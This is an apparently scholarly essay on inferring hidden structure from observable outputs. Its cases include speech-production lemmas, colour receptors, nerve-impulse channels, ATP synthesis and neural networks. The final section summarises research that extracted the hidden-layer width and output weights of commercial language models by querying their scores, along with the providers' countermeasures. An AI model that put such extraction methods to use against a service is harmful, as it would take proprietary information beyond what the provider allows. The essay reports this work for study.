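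*A phonetician's view of Phonological Encoding* (Keating, 2000) summarises the most detailed version of this theory, which Willem Levelt, Ardi Roelofs and Antje Meyer published in 1999. The functional argument for a lemma is that a speaker building a sentence needs to know early whether a word is a noun or a verb, but doesn't need its sounds until later.

Alfonso Caramazza proposed in 1997 that the lemma doesn't exist. In his model, meaning activates word forms directly, with separate forms for speech and writing. A separate network stores grammatical properties, which a speaker reaches mainly through the word form. Both sides accept that meaning, grammar and sound are different kinds of information. They disagree about whether a speaker has to select a grammatical representation, shared by speech and writing, before retrieving a word's form.

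Speech errors were an early source of evidence. In one of Levelt's examples, someone who meant to say "Don't burn your fingers" said "Don't burn your toes". Speakers choose the wrong word less than once in a thousand words, and it is usually related in meaning to the word they intended. Other errors rearrange sounds, as when a minister says "With this wing I thee red". These two kinds of error suggest that speakers choose a word in one step and assemble its sounds in another.

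In Roelofs's model of the first step, active concepts pass some activation to related ones. Seeing a sheep activates the lemma for "sheep" strongly and the one for "goat" slightly. The probability of selecting a lemma at any moment is its activation divided by the total for all lemmas, so a speaker will occasionally say "goat". The model also predicts that seeing the word "goat" slows someone naming a picture of a sheep more than seeing an unrelated word such as "house" does. Experiments confirmed this. The delay was largest when the picture and the word appeared together, and the model fitted the times closely.

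This is good evidence for a step at which related words compete, but Caramazza's model can include one too. He can attribute word substitutions and delays to the step from meaning to word form, and sound errors to the step from word form to individual sounds. Neither result requires the competing units to contain grammatical information.

Tip-of-the-tongue states, in which people are sure they know a word but can't produce it, seemed to offer a more direct test. In Italian, a noun's grammatical gender is often unrelated to its meaning, so someone who knows the gender must have retrieved something about the word itself. In 1997, Gabriella Vigliocco and colleagues gave Italian speakers definitions of rare words. Those who had a word on the tip of their tongue reported its gender correctly far more often than chance, even when they couldn't report any of its sounds. We would expect this if they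 had selected the lemma but not reached the lexeme.

Caramazza and Michele Miozzo repeated the test in the same year and also asked for the word's first sound. Speakers did better than chance on both questions, but those who knew the gender were no more likely to know the first sound. Suppose speakers know the gender of 70% of the words and the first sound of 50%. If the two are unrelated, speakers should know the first sound without the gender for 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% of words, but that percentage should be zero if they can reach the sounds only after retrieving the gender.

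Roelofs, Meyer and Levelt replied that selecting a lemma doesn't automatically make its gender available. A speaker might select the lemma, fail to retrieve the gender and still retrieve some of the word's sounds. This is consistent with their theory, but it makes tip-of-the-tongue states much less useful as a test, because a missing gender is no longer evidence against the lemma.

Homophones led to a more precise prediction. People name things more slowly if the names are rare. Levelt reports that it takes about 200 ms longer to name a picture of a moth than one of a mouth, and he wanted to know whether this delay arises at the lemma or the lexeme. "We" and "wee" have different lemmas, since one is a pronoun and the other an adjective, but in his theory they share a lexeme. If the delay arises at the lemma, "wee" should be as slow to produce as "vile", which is equally rare. If it arises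 at the lexeme, "wee" should be as fast as "me", which is about as common as "we".

In 1994, Jörg Jescheniak and Levelt had Dutch speakers translate English words into Dutch homophones. The speakers produced rare homophones as fast as common words and much faster than other rare words. Levelt took this as proof that the delay for rare words arises at the lexeme, the word's form, which homophones share. In Caramazza's model, speakers mainly reach a word's grammar through its form. A shared lexeme is a problem for this model because a single form can't indicate whether the word is a pronoun or an adjective.

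In 2001, Caramazza and colleagues reported the opposite result. In picture-naming experiments in English and Chinese, people were as slow to say rare homophones such as "nun" as other rare words, even though "nun" sounds like the common word "none". Two years later, Jescheniak, Meyer and Levelt published new data in which rare homophones again benefited from sounding like common words. The two groups used different tasks and languages, and the disagreement remains unresolved.

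Keating also pointed out that if two homophones share one stored form, speakers should pronounce them identically, apart from effects of the surrounding words. Susanne Gahl tested this in 2008 on recordings of telephone conversations. She found that speakers took less time to pronounce the more common word in pairs such as "time" and "thyme", even after she allowed for a range of contextual differences. This is evidence against a theory with shared forms but doesn't rule it out, because a rare lemma might take longer to select, and a speaker who is still planning might stretch the word.

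Researchers still dispute whether the lemma exists. Levelt wrote in *Producing spoken language* (1999) that there was broad consensus on the general flow from concepts to grammar to sound, and that disagreements were about details such as feedback between levels. A year later, Keating, writing from outside the field, described the separation of grammar and form as controversial. More recent critics have questioned whether words are the right units at all. In 2023, Alexandra Krauska and Ellen Lau argued that the lemma wrongly ties together one piece of meaning, one piece of grammar and one form, when languages often combine them in pieces of different sizes. In 2024, Gahl and Harald Baayen returned to "time" and "thyme" with a model that learns to map meanings directly onto forms, without a stored lemma. They found that the model helped predict how long speakers took to say each word.

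The experiments have made some versions of each theory hard to maintain. The Italian results don't fit a lemma theory on which speakers must retrieve a word's gender before any of its sounds, or a theory that doesn't separate a word's grammar from its sounds. The evidence is much less clear on whether speech and writing share a grammatical level, and both sides have cited evidence from patients with brain damage.

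### What selective damage can show

In 1991, Caramazza and Argye Hillis described two patients who had more difficulty with verbs than with nouns, one only in speech and the other only in writing. These cases are a problem for the lemma by Davies's standard, because if a single representation of a verb helps to explain both how someone says it and how they write it, damage to that representation should affect both.

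The patients' difficulty complicates the lemma theory but doesn't refute it. A defender can suppose that the damage lies between the lemma and one kind of word form. But because the difficulty affected verbs in particular, the defender also has to explain why connections beyond the lemma are organised by grammatical class.

Pairs of patients like these show a double dissociation, in which one patient does badly on one task and well on another, and the second patient shows the reverse. Neuropsychologists have often inferred that the two tasks depend on separate components, or modules, because a general loss of ability or a difference in difficulty between the tasks can't easily produce both patterns.

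In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), David Plaut gave a counterexample. Some patients read concrete words such as "desk" much better than abstract words such as "fate", and at least one patient had shown the reverse. Plaut examined a neural network he had developed with Tim Shallice that pronounced written words by way of their meanings. It had no separate component for concrete or abstract words. He and Shallice had given concrete words more semantic features than abstract words, and during training the network came to rely more on a group of clean-up units to settle on the exact meanings of concrete words.

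Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning affected abstract words more than concrete ones, because the clean-up units could still repair many of the concrete words. Severe damage to the clean-up units affected concrete words more. The network therefore produced both patterns of impairment, although every word used the same parts.

Plaut also found that lesions of the same size in the same place could have quite different effects, because each removed a different random set of connections. This matters when researchers select the most striking patients. Suppose 1,000 lesions reduce performance on each of two tasks by an average of 50 percentage points, with independent random variation and a standard deviation of 10 points on each task. About 17 lesions will affect the first task at least 30 points more than the second, and about 17 will do the opposite. Someone who saw one patient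 from each group might infer two modules from chance variation.

A large, repeatable dissociation is still evidence against the idea that every part contributes equally to both tasks. In Plaut's network, the clean-up units mattered more for concrete words, but it would be wrong to call them the concrete-word module, since abstract words use them too. To infer a particular internal structure from a pattern of damage, an investigator needs a model of how the intact system works and how it breaks, just as the engineer needed to know whether addition could fail gradually.

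## What was found when inferred structures could at last be observed?

Plaut could explain how damage to his network produced its errors because he had built the network and could examine every connection. Scientists studying eyes, nerves and cells often had to infer hidden parts decades before anyone could observe them. In research on colour vision, nerve impulses and the way cells capture energy, scientists later observed these parts with new instruments, so we can compare what they inferred with what they found.

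### Three receptors for colour

In a colour-matching experiment, a person adjusts a mixture of lights in one patch until it looks the same as a test light in another. Two lights aren't enough to match every test light, but most people can do it with three suitable ones, such as a red, a green and a blue, although they sometimes have to add one of the three to the test light instead of the mixture.

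Thomas Young suggested a reason in 1802, before anyone had measured such matches carefully. He argued that a point on the retina could hardly contain a separate kind of particle for every wavelength of light, so it probably had only a few kinds, perhaps three. In the 1850s, James Clerk Maxwell measured matches with spinning discs of coloured paper and then with light from the spectrum. Hermann von Helmholtz developed Young's idea into a theory that three kinds of nerve fibre produce the sensations of red, green and violet.

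Suppose a receptor's response depends only on how much light it absorbs. Its response is then

Rᵢ = Σ Sᵢ(λ) E(λ),

where E(λ) is the energy of the light at wavelength λ, Sᵢ(λ) is the sensitivity of receptor type i at that wavelength, and the sum covers all wavelengths. Two lights look the same if they give the same three responses. A person who has to make three numbers equal needs three lights to adjust, by the same reasoning about dimensions as in the rank test for hidden states. Strictly, this shows only that three independent signals reach the later stages of vision. An eye could have more receptor types if their signals merged into three. Human eyes do have a fourth type, the rods, but these contribute little in bright light.

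The color matches don't determine the sensitivity curves. Multiplying the three curves by any invertible three-by-three matrix gives new curves that predict exactly the same matches, just as a change of internal coordinates leaves the outputs of a linear system unchanged. For example, one eye might have receptors L, M and S, which are most sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths. Another eye would make the same matches if its long-wavelength receptors contained both the L and the M pigment and responded to the sum, L + M.

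| Light | L | M | S | L + M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 40 | 10 | 100 |
| Q | 90 | 40 | 10 | 130 |
| R | 60 | 70 | 10 | 130 |

Two lights have the same values of L and M exactly when they have the same values of L + M and M. The same lights therefore match for both eyes, so no further matches could distinguish one eye from the other.

In the 1880s, Arthur König and Conrad Dieterici narrowed the choice by studying people who need only two lights to match every colour, apparently because they lack one type of receptor. Someone without L receptors can't distinguish P from Q, and someone without M receptors can't distinguish P from R. An eye with the mixed receptor could also confuse P with Q after losing one type, but it would still distinguish P from R after losing any one type, because they differ in both M and L + M. People who confuse P with R are therefore evidence against the mixed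 receptor.

The same reasoning can recover the whole set of curves. Let c list the amounts of the three matching lights that match a given light. Receptor 1 responds to that light with a weighted sum, t₁·c, whose weights are unknown. Let d₂ be the difference in c between two lights that people without receptor 2 confuse, and let d₃ be the corresponding difference for people without receptor 3. Both groups still have receptor 1, and it must respond equally to the lights they confuse, so

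t₁·d₂ = 0,  t₁·d₃ = 0.

These two equations fix the three weights up to a common factor. Doing the same for the other receptors fixes the shape of every curve, but not its height.

This works only if the remaining receptors are normal. An experimenter can partly check this, because people with two normal types should accept every match that people with all three accept. Many colour-blind people do, but others reject some of these matches, which suggests that one of their receptors has an altered curve.

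In the 1960s, experimenters began shining narrow beams through single cones, the receptors for colour, to measure which wavelengths each one absorbed. *Cone Photoreceptor Sensitivities and Unique Hue Chromatic Responses* gives peaks at about 420, 530 and 560 nanometres for the three human pigments. The estimated sensitivities of cones in the intact eye peak at about 440–450, 530–540 and 560–570 nanometres. The peaks differ mainly because the yellowish lens and a yellow pigment in the retina absorb some of the light before it reaches the cones. The agreement is good, but most of the estimates for the intact eye already combine colour matches with data on cone absorption, so the comparison isn't a fully independent check.

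Measuring single cones can also show whether one receptor contains two pigments, as in the L + M example. *Alouatta Trichromatic Color Vision* reports measurements of ten cones from howler monkeys. Eight had peaks near 530 nanometres and two near 557, as expected if each cone makes only one pigment. Ten is a small sample, but researchers have been able to sort many more cones in living people since 1999, when Austin Roorda and David Williams mapped the three types in human eyes. Sabesan, Hofer and Roorda (2015), in *Characterizing the Human Cone Photoreceptor Mosaic via Dynamic Photopigment Densitometry*, sorted cones more efficiently by measuring how fast light bleached each cone's pigment. They estimated that they confused L and M cones less than 5% of the time, and mapping one person's cones took three to nine hours.

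Jeremy Nathans and colleagues identified the genes for the three cone pigments in 1986. They found that men with red–green colour blindness often lacked one of the genes or had a hybrid of two. A missing gene supports König's assumption that such people have lost one receptor and kept the others, but a hybrid gene can also produce a pigment with a shifted spectral sensitivity curve.

Helmholtz was wrong about what happens after the receptors respond. Researchers later recorded from nerve cells that compare the signals from different cones, for instance by responding to L − M, so no type of cone produces a sensation of red by itself. The L cones are most sensitive to yellowish green light, not red. Colour matches could not have revealed that nerve cells compare the signals, because L − M, M and S would predict the same matches as L, M and S.

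### Fitting the currents in a squid's nerve

Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, set out equations for the nerve impulse, a brief reversal of the voltage across the membrane of a nerve fibre. In 1945, when they could record the voltage but not the separate currents that produced it, they had published four possible explanations for the reversal. Huxley (2002) recalled that all four were wrong.

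By 1949, Hodgkin and Huxley could hold the membrane of a squid's giant nerve fibre at a chosen voltage and record the current through it. When they replaced the sodium outside the fibre with choline, which can't cross the membrane, the outward potassium current remained. They subtracted this from the total to get the sodium current, then calculated each ion's conductance, which measures how easily the ion crosses the membrane at a given moment.

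They described the potassium conductance by

g_K = G_K n⁴,  dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn,

where G_K is the maximum conductance, n lies between 0 and 1, and the rates α and β depend only on the voltage. After a sudden change of voltage, n moves exponentially towards a new value with time constant τ = 1/(α + β). If n goes from 0 to 1, the conductance rises as G_K(1 − e^(−t/τ))⁴. If n goes from 1 to 0, the conductance falls as G_K e^(−4t/τ). After one time constant, the rising conductance has reached only 16% of its maximum, while the falling one has already dropped to 2%. The recordings had this shape, with a delay at the start of each rise but none at the start of each fall.

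One could imagine that potassium ions cross only where four independently moving particles are all in the right position. If each is there with probability n, all four are there with probability n⁴.

Sodium behaves differently, because its conductance rises and then falls again even if the voltage stays at its new value. The fall is due to inactivation. Hodgkin and Huxley wrote

g_Na = G_Na m³h,

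where m rises quickly and h falls more slowly. In the corresponding picture, three particles open the path for sodium and another particle blocks it. Both m and h obey equations like the one for n, with their own rates.

The data didn't require these choices. The real potassium conductance rose with more of a delay than the equations gave, and a fifth or sixth power might have fitted better, but Hodgkin and Huxley didn't think the improvement was worth the extra complication. For inactivation, they also considered a single variable with a second-order equation, which would have corresponded roughly to particles that open the path and then undergo a chemical change. They chose two independent variables because these were simpler to apply to their results.

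They then used the equations to calculate an impulse travelling along a fibre, without adjusting anything to fit recordings of real impulses. They had to guess the speed and solve the equations step by step, and the calculated voltage went towards plus or minus infinity unless the guess was right. The speed that worked was 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2.

This was an impressive success, but they warned that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had imagined. Very different equations could probably have done as well. They concluded only that fairly simple voltage-dependent changes in the membrane's permeability were enough to explain the impulse.

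Hodgkin and Huxley's data did rule out one mechanism. They had first thought that carrier molecules with a large negative charge transported sodium ions across the membrane. As they moved, these carriers should have produced a large outward current before the inward sodium current, but the recordings showed no sign of one.

### Gating currents, single channels and structures

Any charged particle that moves within the membrane should produce a small current of its own. Hodgkin and Huxley couldn't detect such a current and thought it could hardly be more than a few per cent of the peak sodium current. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* (Catacuzzeno, Michelucci and Franciolini, 2025) recounts that experimenters recorded these "gating currents" about 20 years later. The currents were about 2% of the peak sodium current.

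Hodgkin and Huxley had also estimated how much charge moves. The sodium conductance could rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7, when the voltage changed by only 4 millivolts. If a single elementary charge moved across the membrane, the same rise would require a change of 25 millivolts, so they estimated that about six charges (25 / 4) move. Later experiments on a sodium channel from muscle confirmed that charge moves, but found about twelve charges.

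The charges turned out to be parts of ion channels, proteins with a pore that ions pass through. Catacuzzeno and colleagues point out that Hodgkin and Huxley never mentioned channels in their papers, though they suggested that many sodium ions cross at each of a small number of active patches. In 1976, Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann recorded the current through single channels for the first time. Each channel switched abruptly between closed and open, so a smooth conductance curve is the average of many switches.

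The 1952 equations did less well on inactivation. Their inactivation variable, h, depends only on voltage and time, so a channel is equally likely to inactivate in the next moment whether or not its activating particles have moved. Bezanilla and Armstrong (1977), in *Inactivation of the sodium channel. I. Sodium current experiments*, found that inactivation in squid fibres began only after a lag of several hundred microseconds. If h were independent of activation, inactivation should have begun at once.

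If a separate charged particle caused inactivation, its movement should have added to the gating current. In *Inactivation of the sodium channel. II. Gating current experiments*, Armstrong and Bezanilla (1977) found no part of the gating current with the time course of inactivation. But inactivation did affect the charge that moved during activation. After a voltage pulse too short to cause inactivation, nearly all of this charge returned promptly. After a longer pulse, only about a third did, because inactivation temporarily held the rest in place. When they destroyed inactivation with pronase, an enzyme that digests proteins, the charge was no longer held in place. They proposed a model in which inactivation depends on voltage only because it depends on activation.

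Sodium channels can inactivate without opening first. Horn and Vandenberg (1984), in *Statistical properties of single sodium channels*, tested whether channels must open before inactivating. They used cells from a rat's pituitary gland, and mostly a patch of membrane that contained exactly one channel. They compared 25 models with up to five states, checking predictions such as how long the channel stayed open and how soon it first opened. The comparison eliminated the Hodgkin–Huxley model and every model in which a channel must open before inactivating. Inactivation can therefore depend on the movements that prepare a channel to open without depending on the opening itself.

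Researchers later worked out the structures of the channels, which appear to match the exponents in the equations. Many potassium channels have four identical subunits, each with its own voltage sensor. A sodium channel has four similar domains, numbered I to IV, each with a sensor. According to *SCN4A Channelopathies*, sensors I to III mainly contribute to activation, while sensor IV is more closely linked to fast inactivation. Sensors I to III might therefore correspond to the three m particles, and sensor IV to the single h particle.

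This is partly luck, since the 1952 data didn't single out the number four for potassium. The sensors' roles are also less neatly separated than they are in the equations. Hsu, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Regulation of Na+ channel inactivation by the DIII and DIV voltage-sensing domains*, found that sensor IV regulates how soon inactivation begins, while sensor III determines how soon the channel recovers from it. Still, sensor IV makes the idea of a voltage-sensitive part for inactivation look more plausible than it did in 1977, though only without the claim that this part works independently.

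The blocking particle had a more complicated history. Around 1970, Clay Armstrong put a molecule with a long, water-repelling tail inside squid nerve fibres. It entered open potassium channels and made their current fade much as the sodium current fades. He and Francisco Bezanilla then suggested that sodium channels have a built-in, tethered blocker. Later researchers identified a likely candidate, a group of three amino acids between the channel's domains III and IV.

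Liu, Bassetto and colleagues (2023) point out in *A mechanistic reinterpretation of fast inactivation in voltage-gated Na+ channels* that this group binds far from the pore in recent high-resolution structures. Their experiments suggest that two rings of water-repelling amino acids close the inner end of the pore after the group binds. However, *Structural basis of fast N-type inactivation in Kv channels* cites evidence that a tethered blocker does inactivate a fruit fly potassium channel on a similar timescale to sodium channels, so two currents can fade at similar rates for different reasons.

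### The missing compound between respiration and ATP

Cells power much of their activity with ATP, a molecule they make by attaching phosphate to a related molecule, ADP. In mitochondria, the parts of a cell that carry out respiration, a chain of enzymes passes electrons from food molecules to oxygen. This releases the energy for making ATP. Biochemists in the 1940s could measure how much oxygen mitochondria used and how much phosphate they attached to ADP, but didn't know how the energy got from one reaction to the other.

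When cells break down sugar, one enzyme uses the energy from an oxidation to form a phosphate compound, and another transfers the phosphate to ADP. From this, biochemists inferred that respiration produced a similar high-energy compound, which they wrote as A~B. Breaking the bond between A and B would release enough energy to make ATP.

According to Mitchell's *Nobel Lecture*, nobody obtained experimental evidence for any version of this hypothesis, despite intensive work in many laboratories. It was also puzzling that mitochondria seemed to need membranes to couple respiration to ATP synthesis, since a reaction between dissolved compounds shouldn't need them. Another puzzle was that substances with no obvious chemical property in common, such as dinitrophenol and salicylate, could "uncouple" the processes, so that respiration continued without making ATP.

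In 1961, Peter Mitchell proposed that the intermediate compounds were elusive because they didn't exist. In his theory, respiration separates hydrogen ions (protons) from hydroxide ions across a membrane. This creates a difference in acidity and a voltage, and an enzyme in the membrane uses both to make ATP. At a typical concentration of phosphate, Mitchell's calculation gives approximately

log₁₀([ATP] / [ADP]) = ΔpH + ΔV/60 − 7,

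where the brackets stand for concentrations, ΔpH is the difference in acidity and ΔV is the voltage in millivolts. Equal amounts of ATP and ADP would therefore require, for example, a difference of 2 pH units and 300 millivolts, which together are equivalent to 420 millivolts. Passing electrons from succinate, a molecule that cells make from food, to oxygen provides about 750 millivolts, so the proposal was at least energetically possible.

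The theory also explained the puzzles. Without an intact membrane, nothing would keep the ions apart. The uncouplers would work by letting protons cross the membrane, so they needn't resemble one another in other ways. Experimenters later confirmed that many carry protons across artificial membranes.

Mitchell and Jennifer Moyle gave small amounts of oxygen to rat liver mitochondria that had run out of it, and found that the surrounding liquid became more acidic. This showed that respiration moves protons, but the movement might have had no role in making ATP.

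A more direct test was to create the gradient without respiration. *An update of the chemiosmotic theory* describes the 1966 "acid bath" experiment, in which André Jagendorf and Ernest Uribe produced ATP by suddenly imposing a pH difference on chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that carry out photosynthesis. Chloroplasts normally use light to make ATP, but these made it without light. *The New Unified Theory of ATP Synthesis/Hydrolysis and Muscle Contraction*, which defends a rival theory, gives a version of the procedure in which the experimenter soaks chloroplast membranes at pH 4.0 and then transfers them to a solution at pH 8.3 that contains ADP and phosphate.

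Defenders of the chemical intermediate still had an explanation that the acid bath couldn't rule out. Respiration might make A~B, which could either make ATP or drive a proton pump. If the pump could run backwards, an imposed gradient would produce A~B, which would then make ATP in the usual way.

In 1974, Efraim Racker and Walther Stoeckenius made that reply much harder to defend. They built artificial vesicles, tiny bubbles of membrane, and added two proteins. One came from a salt-loving microbe and pumps protons when light shines on it. The other was the enzyme that makes ATP in cow heart mitochondria. When they turned on the light, the vesicles made ATP. The vesicles had no respiratory chain to produce A~B, and it would have been a strange coincidence if the microbe's protein had produced the compound the cow's enzyme needed.

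Other experimenters have since measured the gradient inside chloroplasts. *Electrometric and Electron Paramagnetic Resonance Measurements* describes probe molecules whose signal depends on acidity. A chromium compound that can't cross the membrane suppresses the signal from probes outside, so the remaining signal comes from the interior. The interior becomes more acidic when light shines on the chloroplasts.

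Mitchell was wrong about several details. His 1961 diagrams showed the inside of a mitochondrion as the acidic side, but respiration pumps protons out, which leaves the inside less acidic. Chloroplasts match his diagrams better. His formula also allowed only one proton per ATP, while later work found roughly three to five, depending on the organism. With one proton, a difference of 4 pH units could support only one molecule of ATP for every thousand of ADP. With three, the exponent becomes 3 × 4 − 7 = 5, and the same difference could support a hundred thousand ATP for every ADP.

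Mitchell was also wrong about how ATP synthase works. Protons turn a rotor inside the enzyme, and the rotation forces the active sites to release ATP. He had thought that the proton gradient pulled the components of water out of the active site in opposite directions. For respiration, *chemiosmosis now* reports that the protein structures confirm the general principle of proton pumping. It also reports that one complex works in a more complicated way than Mitchell first guessed, although its mechanism derives from a hypothesis he proposed later.

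### Which inferences survived?

We can't estimate from these cases how often inferred structures turn out to exist, because the cases aren't a random sample of the hidden structures scientists have posited. They are famous and well documented, and in each one somebody eventually observed the relevant parts. Many other posited structures still can't be observed.

| Case | What the early data fixed | What scientists added | What later observations showed |
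|---|---|---|---|
| Colour vision | Three independent signals and, with colour-blind observers, the curves | A separate sensation for each receptor | Three types of cone with roughly the expected curves, whose signals later cells compare |
| Nerve impulse | Sodium and potassium conductances that change with voltage and time | Independent particles for activation and inactivation | Moving charges in separate channels, with inactivation dependent on activation |
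| ATP synthesis | A transfer of energy from respiration to ATP | A high-energy compound | A proton gradient |

Most of the inferred features that survived were those the data had determined, given reasonable assumptions. A structural realist such as Worrall would expect roughly this, since ideas about relations lasted better than ideas about the things related. In the ATP case, though, the data had determined very little. The chemical theory was right that energy was transferred somehow, but this isn't much of a success because almost any mechanism would have to do that.

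Some guesses that went beyond the data were also correct. Young proposed three kinds of color receptor before Maxwell's measurements, and the fourth power in the potassium equation matches the four sensors of a potassium channel, although a fifth or sixth power might have fitted the currents better. A feature that the data do not determine may still be real, but a good fit to those data is no reason to believe in it.

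Hindsight can also make it seem that the data never supported a claim that turned out to be false. The nerve impulse is the best of these cases for avoiding that mistake, because Hodgkin and Huxley recorded which of their claims the data supported before anyone could look inside the membrane. They treated voltage-dependent permeability as established and the particles as an illustration. Later experimenters rejected one of those particles, the independent blocking particle.

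## What do a neural network's outputs reveal about its inside?

Decades passed before anyone could compare Hodgkin and Huxley's hypothetical particles with the membrane itself. Anyone who has the file that stores an artificial neural network can immediately compare a proposed structure with the network, because the file contains every part. But people who can only send inputs to a commercial network and read its answers must infer what is inside, as Ashby's engineer had to do with a sealed box.

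A neural network consists of many small calculations called units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the results together with a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed function to the total to get its activation. A common function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Units between the network's input and output are called hidden units. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs are close to the desired ones.

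### Two changes that leave the output alone

Take a network with one input, x, and two hidden units:

y = 3·ReLU(2x − 4) + ReLU(x).

Reordering the units in a layer doesn't change the network's outputs, because the units contribute to a sum. A layer of ten units has 10! = 3,628,800 equivalent orders.

Now double the first unit's incoming weight and bias, and halve its outgoing weight:

y = 1.5·ReLU(4x − 8) + ReLU(x).

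Doubling a number also doubles its ReLU, so the two changes cancel.

| Input | First unit, original | First unit, rescaled | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 5 | 6 | 12 | 23 |

These are changes of coordinates, like those that turned two connected stores into two separate ones. The internal quantities of that linear system could be mixed in any invertible way without changing the output, but most mixtures of a network's units would change its output, because ReLU acts on each unit separately. In this respect, the non-linear steps make a network's inside easier to identify than the linear system's.

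### Recovering a network from its function

The graph of y consists of straight pieces, and its slope changes at x = 0 and x = 2, each time because a unit switches on. From the change at x = 2, an observer can infer that some unit computes a multiple of x − 2. The slope rises there by 6, which is the product of the unit's incoming and outgoing weights, so only the individual values of those two weights remain unknown.

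Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, extended this reasoning to many layers. If a network has two inputs, the points where a first-layer unit switches on or off form a straight line across the plane of possible inputs. A second-layer unit's line bends wherever it crosses a first-layer unit's line, because the first-layer unit starts or stops contributing there. The size of the bend depends on the weight between the two units.

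The bends also show which unit comes first, because the line that bends belongs to the later unit. By contrast, outputs couldn't reveal the order of doubling and adding. Rolnick and Körding proved that complete knowledge of the function determines the number of layers, the number of units in each, and the hidden layers' weights and biases, up to reordering and rescaling.

The proof covers almost all fully connected ReLU networks that meet certain conditions, including that the lines of any two connected units cross somewhere. If a later unit is active only when an earlier one is inactive, a small change to the weight between them doesn't change any output, so no method could recover that weight. In experiments on small networks, Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with up to four layers, and most of the second layer of two-layer networks.

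Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, had proved a similar theorem for networks that use σ(x) = tanh(x/2), a smooth function with no corners. The output determines the layers, units, weights and biases, with two exceptions. Reordering hidden units doesn't change the output, and neither does reversing the signs of all the weights and the bias attached to a hidden unit.

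Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, explain the idea behind the proof. The network's values for ordinary numbers also determine its values for complex numbers. There, σ goes to infinity at the odd multiples of πi. A first-layer unit σ(wt + θ), where t is the input, therefore goes to infinity at

t = ((2m + 1)πi − θ) / w

for every whole number m. These points, called poles, are 2π/|w| apart, so their spacing gives the size of the weight. The poles of each second-layer unit crowd together around those of the first layer, a third layer's crowd around the second's, and the number of levels of crowding gives the network's depth.

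This theorem also has exceptions. If two hidden units have the same incoming weights and bias, they always have the same activation, so their outgoing weights affect the output only through their sum. Fefferman and Markel exclude such cases by assuming, among other things, that no weight is zero and that no two biases in a layer have the same absolute value.

Both theorems also require the observer to know what kind of network is in the box. Suppose it might use the logistic function, s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), instead of tanh. Since

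tanh(x/2) = 2s(x) − 1,

an engineer can replace a hidden tanh unit with a logistic one by doubling its outgoing weights and adjusting the next layer's biases. The outputs stay the same, but the activation now lies between 0 and 1 instead of between −1 and 1. The uniqueness theorem still holds within the tanh family, but it can't establish that the network belongs to that family.

### The width of a language model's last layer

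These methods don't work on commercial language models, which are far larger, contain other kinds of components, and take text as input instead of numbers that an experimenter can vary smoothly. But one feature of their internal structure has a simple effect on their outputs.

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If the last hidden layer has h activations, listed as g, the scores are

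z = Wg,

where W is a table of weights with one row for each token. A model might have 32,000 tokens but only 4,096 activations in this layer.

Suppose there were two activations, a and b, and four tokens with scores a, b, a + b and a − b. For every prompt, the third score would be the sum of the first two and the fourth would be their difference, so the scores would lie on a two-dimensional plane in four-dimensional space. In general, a table of scores for many prompts has rank at most h, for the same reason that a box's hidden states limit the rank of its input–output table. The rank equals h if the last layer's activations vary in all h dimensions and W preserves them all.

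*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used this fact to find the widths of two OpenAI models, ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048). The same method gave 757 for GPT-2 Small, whose known width is 768, because the model's activations effectively used only 757 dimensions. The rank is therefore a lower bound on the width, just as the number of distinguishable states in a finite-state machine is a lower bound on its total number of states.

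They also recovered W itself for ada and babbage, up to an invertible change of coordinates, as with the matrices of a linear system.

OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make this kind of analysis harder. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) wrote in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that OpenAI's services still met the assumptions of the 2024 work. They studied a further constraint, which arises because most language models adjust the last layer's activations to a fixed overall size. This puts the activations on a sphere, which W stretches into a many-dimensional ellipsoid. Finding that ellipsoid would narrow the unknown change of coordinates to a rotation or reflection.

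Finlayson and colleagues did this for a model of width 64. The time to fit the ellipsoid grows with the sixth power of the width, so a model of width 4,096 would take about 69 billion (64⁶) times as long. They consider known methods infeasible for commercial models.

The layers below are even harder to infer from outputs. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, a preprint about toy networks, Khilar (2026) added two hidden units with identical incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights. Their effects cancelled, so widening the layer from 32 to 34 units changed no outputs. In the same layer, the outputs effectively did not constrain 1,792 of the 2,048 incoming weights, because the inputs varied in only 8 of 64 dimensions.

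Claims about representations can be more reliable than claims about weights. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, review results showing that two language models of the same design, trained ideally on unlimited data, would have the same last-layer activations up to a linear transformation. They prove a weaker result for earlier layers. If the later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the earlier layers' activations agree up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²).

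This error grows quickly at first, reaching 0.14 at L = 0.01. Nelson and colleagues also acknowledge that the condition on distances is hard to check. They cite work showing that two models can give nearly the same probabilities while having quite different activations, even in the last layer.

### Hidden states that last beyond one token

The rank of a table of next-token scores reflects the design of the model's last layer, so it doesn't show how the model summarises the preceding text. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) used a larger table to study that summary. Each row was a possible preceding text, and each group of columns gave the model's next-token scores after adding one possible continuation.

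They found that, for a range of models, tables of much lower rank could approximate these tables well, and that the quality of the approximation stayed consistent as the tables grew. The width of the last layer doesn't explain this result, since it limits only the scores for a single next token. The low-rank structure was absent at the start of training and emerged early on.

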